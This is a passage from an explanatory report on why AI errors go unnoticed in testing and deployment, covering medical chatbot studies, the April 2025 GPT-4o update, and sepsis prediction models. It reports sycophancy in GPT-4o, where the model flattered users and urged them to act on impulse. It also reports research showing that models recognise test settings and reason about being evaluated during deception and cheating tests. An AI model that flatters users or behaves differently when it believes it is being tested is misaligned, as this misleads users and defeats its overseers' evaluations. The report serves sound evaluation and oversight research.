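People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in up to about 48% of cases.

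Some of the loss happened because people wrote the prompts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them left out information the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Averaged over the three models, the models failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases when they worked alone and about 31% in conversation. Users therefore affect the error rate as well as deciding which answers to accept.

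The rest of the loss came after the model answered. In about half or more of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer did not include one. This is underreliance, which the four-factor formula leaves out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

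*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) attributes this kind of gap to users' difficulty in giving the necessary context, and studies chatbots that ask for it. Better questions might recover much of the missing context, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

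Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results, using 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models typically reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

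They also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing the right action in one scenario than in another, real people scored only about two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

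The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to pass on symptoms from a written case that also contained irrelevant details. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully and think harder about the reply. The scoring may also favour the models, since one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and the models may have listed more conditions than people did. Neither the use of written cases nor the scoring easily explains why people with a search engine did at least as well as people with a chatbot.

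### Evidence from newer models

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current models.

The closest match is a trial in China, described in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, which copies an entry from a public trial register. Laypeople answered a question about diagnosis and urgency without help, then answered again after looking up information with either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine. Because the researchers collected first answers, they could calculate how often people switched to right or wrong advice. Syfrah, which also copies the register, lists the trial as completed, with a target of 6,360 participants. The results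 don't seem to be public yet.

Most tests of newer models have no human users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, asking whether the person needed emergency care, other medical care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency of a case, and the researchers warn that their results do not show that patients can use the models safely without supervision.

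Other researchers simulate the patient. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models for sycophancy, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models that laypeople are most likely to use to diagnose themselves. Its patient is another language model, the kind of substitute that predicted human results poorly in the UK experiment. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the models often failed to ask about past medical history, and nearly all of them mishandled patients' uncertain answers more than 90% of the time. If newer models behave this way with real patients, they will probably also miss information that patients don't volunteer.

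Some developers do test with people. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 participants each talked to one of five experimental agents, which used the model Gemini Flash 2.0 to ask about symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses.

### Prompts that differ from real use

Developers often test models with prompts they wrote themselves or selected because earlier models had failed on them. These prompts help find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate can be very different from the rate in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared results on OpenAI's own set of difficult prompts with what later happened in ChatGPT. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the difficult prompts did little better than chance, correctly predicting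 whether the frequency would rise or fall in only 54% of cases.

Artificial prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's health service 60 written cases and compared its advice with doctors' judgements on a four-level scale of urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) counters that the format of such a test partly determines how many failures it finds. Neither study shows what patients would do with the advice.

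Testing in one language can miss failures in another. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, as a remote clinic might need, and the sixth was a large commercial model. One question concerned a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop the six-month treatment.

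Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer earned 2 points, a partial answer 1, a wrong or useless answer 0, and a harmful answer −1.

| Models | Average score in English | Average score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One large model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

A clinic that chose one of the small models for its English results could be badly surprised by its Hausa results. But an average near zero can include very different failures. One model with extra medical training returned nothing for most Hausa questions, and another sometimes answered in Swahili. Patients can't act on a blank answer, so those failures add little to a, but they may well act on fluent advice to take the wrong drug. The small models gave harmful answers to 5% of the English questions. For the Hausa questions, the figure was 38% if unintelligible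 text counts as harmful and 25% if it doesn't. The two raters agreed poorly on harm (Cohen's kappa was 0.22), and the researchers wrote the rule that gives the 25% figure after seeing the disagreement.

Gabriel and colleagues blame the class of model rather than the language, because the large model coped well with Hausa. The evidence for this is thin. Five small models that each answer 12 questions in two languages account for 120 of the study's 128 answers, which leaves only eight for the large model. Many requests to that model apparently failed for technical reasons. The published averages for the three diseases are consistent with all eight answers being about tuberculosis.

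The drop among the small models is better supported. It rests on about 60 answers in each language, and the second rater also scored these models close to zero in Hausa (0.18). But neither rater had clinical training, and the paper still has blanks where the editions of the treatment guidelines should be.

### Too few trials

A test can also be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that n trials show no failure at all is

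(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate p that is still plausible after n trials with no failures, statisticians set the chance of that result to 5% and solve for p. The answer, known as the rule of three, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 1,000 representative trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3%.

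Users reportedly sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. The table applies the rule to that number.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.8 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 78,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 7,800 |

These numbers are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so a thousand trials in English without a failure set no limit on the failure rate in Hausa. It assumes, too, that testers recognise failures.

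In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, before an urgent care appointment while safety supervisors watched every conversation live. The supervisors never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The result also covers only failures serious enough to meet the criteria for stopping.

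Small tests can miss failures that are not especially rare. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), researchers judged 0.32% of chatbot answers to health questions in Nepali to be unsafe. At that rate, a test of 100 answers would have about a 73% chance of including no unsafe ones. Very large tests can still miss rarer failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations are unlikely to include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

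### Models that recognise a test

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for tests came largely from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

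A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit reasoning about being tested. They found it in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of tests for deception and cheating, compared with 0.018% for real conversations. They found none in tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding problems.

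A model's ability to recognise a test therefore seems to matter most when testers are checking whether it will deceive or cheat. A model that lacks a medical fact will lack it both in tests and in use. But a model that answers more carefully in tests could still have a higher error rate in use, and the study does not measure how much higher. The chain of thought may also understate the problem, since models in the experiments with planted hints often left out what had influenced them.

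### Too short a period

Some failures develop over a long conversation or months of use, after most tests have ended. One of the Claude Code faults in 2026 appeared only when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

Studies with real users can also end too early. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. The experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that help people prepare for a medical appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But they answered the survey immediately after the chat, before they could find out whether the preparation had helped.

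### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it found no evidence that memory does so in general.

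The benchmark-style tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it had not asked the experts who tried the model to look for it. Some of these experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and others thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

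OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable test results and ratings. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the sycophancy clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreement. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Claude users similarly rated some of the riskiest personal conversations above average. Laypeople can also struggle to judge the quality of medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude clearly differently on accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

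OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. For example, someone who asks whether to quit her job may be pleased with an enthusiastic yes, then regret quitting a month later. Her thumbs-up would count in favour of the update because the test would end before she had any regrets.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before release. Its two accounts describe how the decision went wrong, but they include no error rates or estimates of how many people acted on the model's advice.

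### Failures that testers foresaw or caught

The GPT-4o case is weak evidence that tests before release cannot find such failures. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The failure reached users because the company had not yet made this work part of the release process and then overruled the testers who had noticed something. Anthropic could also have caught the harmful word limit in Claude Code earlier, since engineers found the drop in quality once they ran a broader set of evaluations.

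Developers could also include users in more of their tests. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have added to the cost, but a large developer could easily afford such an experiment. It would show whether people can use the answers, though it would not reveal very rare failures or harms that take months to develop.

Failures after deployment are a biased sample for judging tests, because they include only those that the tests missed or the company ignored. Suppose one developer's tests catch 95 of 100 serious faults and another's catch 5 of 10. Each releases a product with five faults, so the public sees the same record from both, although the first developer's tests are much better.

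Lists of incidents and postmortems can't show how often testing fails, because outsiders would also need to know how many faults each developer fixed before release. Developers seldom publish this, and a company has little reason to write a postmortem about an update it never shipped. The UK experiment largely avoids this problem because Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human trial in advance and reported the results for every model, whether or not it had caused any known harm.

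The bias can also run the other way, because users don't notice or report every failure, so the count of failures that got past the tests is incomplete too. If each of the two developers had released 95 faults, of which users noticed only five, the first developer's tests would have caught half of its faults and the second's only 5%.

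## Why errors in use often go unreported

If a developer's tests miss an error, the developer can fix it only if it learns about it some other way. Engineers sometimes find such errors by checking their own records, but they often depend on other people. A user has to notice that something is wrong, blame the AI system for it and report it. Staff then have to tell the report apart from everyday complaints. If the fault lies in the model and the user complained to a deployer, the deployer also has to pass the report on to the developer.

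These invented numbers show how few errors might reach the developer.

| Step | Share that gets through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept wrong outputs | | 1,000 |
| The user later notices the error | 20% | 200 |
| The user blames the AI system | 60% | 120 |
| The user reports it | 10% | 12 |
| Staff recognise a real fault | 50% | 6 |
| The deployer tells the developer | 50% | 3 |

If the deployer made reporting easier and twice as many users reported errors, the developer would hear of six errors instead of three, even though the system was no worse. If users became less attentive and noticed half as many errors, the number of reports would halve and the product would seem to be improving.

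### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for failures that users had not complained about. It used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals, explicit content and attempts to get around ChatGPT's safety rules, then took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations.

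A failure counts as visible if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, repeating the request or expressing frustration, and as invisible if the user gives no such sign. A conversation is mixed if the user objects to one problem but not to another. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels.

| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
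| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company that looks only for overt signs of failure would catch just 12% of failures. It would also flag the mixed conversations, bringing the total to 21%, but staff might then fix only the problem the user mentioned.

The model also sorted the invisible and mixed failures into eight types, and one conversation could belong to several. Three types were each more common than visible failures. In the most common, the "walkaway", the user stops without getting what they came for. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant, and neither remarks on it. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. This type comes closest to overreliance.

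The other types include conversations that drift from the user's goal, go in circles, or have the chatbot contradicting itself without admitting it. Only ten conversations fell into the category for unexplained failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the answer and tend to know the subject.

A failure is "invisible" here if someone reading the conversation cannot see it. This includes cases where a programmer spots a bug in ChatGPT's code, closes the window and fixes it by hand, and cases where a student copies a false date into an essay. Only the student has overrelied on the chatbot, so the 79% does not measure how often users accept wrong outputs.

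Many of these users had no later message in which to complain, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Among conversations with more than one, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%, which means that users reacted to at least one problem in about half of these longer conversations that failed.

Potts and Sudhof also count off-target or inadequate answers as failures, as well as false ones. This broad definition helps explain how 63% of all the conversations could count as failures, and it means that the figure is not the share of conversations in which ChatGPT gave false information.

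The labelling process adds more uncertainty. Three AI models first marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the labels from a short summary of these marks, without seeing the conversation. Its failure labels agreed well with those OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose by the same method (Cohen's kappa was 0.84), but kappa was only 0.62 when both models judged the conversations directly.

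The improvement may be partly due to both models reading the same summary, since a mistake in it would mislead them both. Kappa was 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations themselves to develop the categories, but their agreement figures compare models with each other, not with people. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, a company that may benefit if firms decide they need this kind of monitoring.

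To check whether the results were out of date, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models answer the same messages. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and each newer model failed less than 10% of the time. The researchers report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The rerun suggests that the error rate has fallen but doesn't show whether today's users mention the errors they find. The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of similar models, and it may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

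### When the right answer comes late

Users can't notice an error until they have some way of knowing the right answer. In their 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the ground truth for deployed systems is often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants also complained that they lacked good sets of correct answers to compare outputs with.

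Suppose a law firm drafts 100 contracts a month with an AI tool, and 4 of them contain a clause that will not hold up in a dispute. If the first disputes arise two years after signing, the firm will have issued about 2,400 contracts, 96 of them faulty, before it has any record of an error.

The advice can determine which errors are discovered. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to go to hospital, a doctor examines them and finds nothing seriously wrong. If it wrongly tells someone to stay at home, the error is discovered only if they get worse and seek help, and even then they may not mention the chatbot. A hospital's records could therefore contain most of the unnecessary visits but few of the dangerous delays.

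It may never become clear whether a personal decision, such as leaving a partner, was right, and users who want a chatbot to confirm what they already believe may not try to find out.

### Satisfaction scores and self-reports

Organisations that can't measure errors often ask users how satisfied they are. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or to answer them only when unhappy. Suppose a tool has 900 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones, and 2% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones reply. The survey then collects 18 good ratings and 20 bad ones, so most of the ratings are bad even though 90% of users are satisfied.

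A survey that everyone answered would remove this bias but would still measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, as the ratings of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

People can also misjudge how a tool affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers, paid $150 an hour, completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

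| | Effect of AI on time spent | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down, but they thought it had saved them time. Outside experts had also expected it to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the developers' impression.

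The measured times came from the developers' own records of each task. The developers apparently could not see the overall pattern, perhaps because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and so had no direct comparison. The trial measured time rather than wrong outputs, but it shows how a tool can have a drawback that its users would never report, because they believe it is a benefit.

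Becker and colleagues point out that the slowdown may not apply to other developers, other kinds of project or later models. METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

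METR considers these estimates unreliable. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long a task took.

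METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the second trial shows, because developers seem to have held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The first trial's slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the second trial shows that a tool's effect becomes harder to measure as people rely on it more, because fewer are willing to work without it for comparison.

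METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how AI affected the value of their work, which can differ from its effect on speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour instead of two days, but wouldn't have bothered to make it by hand. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but METR doubts that the true gain is that large.

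### Failures that automatic checks miss

Deployers also monitor for failures with software, which works best when a failure produces an error message or stops the system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in which a system went wrong while all its automatic indicators showed it as healthy.

Wu's system is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily digests, and sends the results through messaging apps. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone found them. A person found about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived.

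In one incident, a damaged character in collected text caused a request to fail. A mistake in the logging code then put the error messages among the notes that a language model was supposed to analyse. The model turned the error messages into a confident account of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. A conventional program might have displayed an error or an empty page, which the user would have been more likely to question.

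The automatic checks also had faults. Wu found that 67 of them had passed for months because they ran no code. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. Most involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

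Like company postmortems, Wu's record covers only failures that the tests missed and someone later noticed. The evidence comes from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the system and draft the paper. Someone who built a system knows what its output should look like, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer failures.

A sequel, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), covers an attempt to automate this kind of reading. The automated observer raised no alarms in its 12 days of full operation. The paper treats this as a quiet period that provides no evidence about the observer's accuracy. During development, the observer had failed silently ten times and had twice reported, confidently but wrongly, that a mechanism it was supposed to protect was at fault.

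*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes failures in much larger systems, which handled about a billion events a day. One system confused two clients with nearly identical records and fetched the wrong profile. It applied the risk rules correctly to that profile, so every later step passed its own checks. The operators took several days to find the fault, which affected only clients with near-duplicate records. Another system skipped part of the data whenever it was too busy to answer within its time limit. Its decisions got worse, but its speed and error statistics stayed normal.

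Pandey describes seven such kinds of failure and concludes that standard metrics miss four of them entirely and detect the other three only partly or late. Pandey does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check the examples. Some of the metrics were also unlikely to detect the failures. ROUGE, for instance, measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text, so there was little reason to expect it to detect a mistaken identity. Pandey made the comparison to support a new monitoring framework, which Pandey credits with detecting all seven.

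Neither Wu nor Pandey reports how many times the systems worked properly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate, with 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of coding agents from seven frameworks. But those runs came from security-focused test sets, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

### Blaming the right cause

A person who notices a problem may not connect it with the software. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses an extreme example, the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software rather than a language model. From 1999 onward, Horizon produced discrepancies in the accounts of local branches. The people who ran the branches noticed the errors and had every reason to complain, but the Post Office treated Horizon's figures as correct and blamed the branch operators, which led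 to more than 700 wrongful prosecutions.

An AI system's explanation can also mislead investigators. Pandey describes a risk-scoring system that correctly flagged risky cases, while the software that explained its decisions kept attributing them to geography instead of the person's behaviour, which was the real reason. Engineers spent time on the wrong part of the system, and the false reason went into audit documents. The fault became apparent when someone changed the geographical data and the predictions barely changed.

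The longest incident in Wu's study was a backup that failed for 60 days. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before discovering that the operating system was blocking access to the disk. It had also been blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal. A deployer investigating a complaint about an AI product may face a similar problem. If its logs don't record which model version or documents produced the answer, finding nothing unusual in them is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

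### Reporting an error and recognising the report

Even a user who recognises that the AI caused an error may not bother to report it, because asking again or correcting the answer by hand is often quicker. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may stay silent if reporting is too burdensome or they don't know they can do it. Some workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. An employee who used a personal chatbot account against company rules would have to admit this to report the error, and a doctor or lawyer might have to admit to not checking the AI's answer.

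The reports that do arrive can look like ordinary variation, as the first complaints about Claude did in August 2025. If a product has 100,000 users and about 500 complain in a normal week, the weekly number will usually vary between about 455 and 545, even if people complain independently of one another. A new fault that gives bad answers to 800 users, 5% of whom complain, adds only 40 complaints, which the company could easily mistake for chance. A fault that affects 16,000 users adds 800 complaints at the same rate, which is hard to miss.

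Specific complaints are easier to recognise. In a week with 500 complaints, forty reports of Thai characters in English answers would stand out, but forty complaints that the product seems worse would not. Subtle errors tend to produce vague complaints, if any.

### Passing information on

Rao and colleagues' report (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) divides the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The right-hand column gives examples for the clothing shop's chatbot.

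| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it give the right returns policy? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does it answer promptly at busy times? |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Do customers understand the answer and act on it? |
| Security | Can attackers misuse it? | Can someone trick it into revealing customers' orders? |
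| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Do its answers respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Does it leave some groups of customers worse off? |

The shop could do well on operational monitoring even if its chatbot gave every customer last year's policy. Finding out what customers do with the answers falls under human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the 87 papers. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that human factors are under-researched. They list gaps in knowledge about who uses a system, what users intend, how they see the system, and how people and the system change each other's behaviour over time. They also think organisations underuse the usage data they already collect. One participant noted that the stakes depend on who the users are, for example children or doctors.

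Privacy makes these gaps harder to close, because the details showing that a nurse copied a wrong dose from a chatbot might also identify the nurse and the patient. Some developers publish only summaries of many conversations. Rao and colleagues cite the researchers behind Clio, Anthropic's tool for producing such summaries, as admitting that it can't definitively establish what a user intended.

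Participants also said that companies gain nothing by reporting incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Disclosure can bring legal trouble too. Participants were unsure what deployers and developers should tell each other, and in what circumstances. One said that customers won't pay for monitoring unless they see the need for it, and another that an organisation can take months to approve even a low-risk study with human subjects. How to reduce the burden of monitoring on users also remains an open question, according to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the findings.

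Details of an error can get lost even when everyone passes the report on. One of Wu's daily digests failed two evenings in a row because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included the reason, but each of the three software components that forwarded it left something out, and the final alert contained only a generic network error. Similarly, a hospital might tell its supplier that a note-taking tool "got a dose wrong" but be unable to share the recording. If the supplier passes that sentence on to the developer, the developer will probably be unable to reproduce the error.

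### What incident databases leave out

Public databases can also record errors that neither the deployer nor the developer reports. Besides the AI Incident Database, they include a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. No central body collects reports of serious flaws. One workshop participant said that the recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

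News outlets are more likely to report errors that are public, well documented and easy to explain. False quotations in a court filing meet all three conditions, because opposing lawyers look for them and judges publish their decisions. Bad advice about debt given in a private conversation usually meets none of these conditions.

Differences in how often errors become public can reverse a comparison between two fields. If lawyers accept 100 serious errors and half become public, a database could record 50. If people accept 1,000 serious errors in private financial advice and 0.5% become public, it could record 5. Law would appear to have ten times as many errors as private financial advice, when it has a tenth as many.

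Bajaj tried to estimate how often public incidents had gone undetected at first. Of 36 incidents that outsiders could verify, Bajaj classed 53% as silent, meaning they emerged only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The set is small, and Bajaj counts one category of failure as silent by definition. The second person to label the incidents was Pandey, whose work Bajaj cites in support. The figure also covers only errors that eventually became public, so it excludes any that nobody traced to an AI system.

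## What has come to light in hospitals, courts and professional firms

Most publicly documented AI errors come from work where someone later checks the output against the right answer. Hospitals learn which patients turned out to be ill, and anyone can look up whether a court decision exists. In the cases below, this check came between two weeks and several years after people began relying on the system.

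### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a statistical formula that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. By the time of the first independent test, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare.

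Hospitals had beforehand gotten most of their information about the sepsis score from Epic, which reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula was proprietary, and doctors who received an alert could not see how often such alerts were right for patients in their hospital.

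In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results at the alert threshold they examined.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
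| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. Staff could notice the false alarms as they happened, but the missed cases were much harder to connect with the model because they produced no alert. Someone had to go through the hospital's records to find and count them, and the results appeared about three years after the model's release.

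Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to determine who had sepsis and when. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about whether and when it began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. The model could then appear to have predicted something the doctor already knew.

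The study measured the model's errors but not the harm from relying on the model. Doctors recognised many of the missed cases themselves. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alerts could add little to what doctors were already doing. Nobody has shown how many patients, if any, were treated late because staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

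*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the first version of the Epic sepsis model had AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore could not safely assume that it would get the accuracy measured at another.

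### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time an outside test found broadly similar results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better at all four than the old one, whose AUC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

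| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
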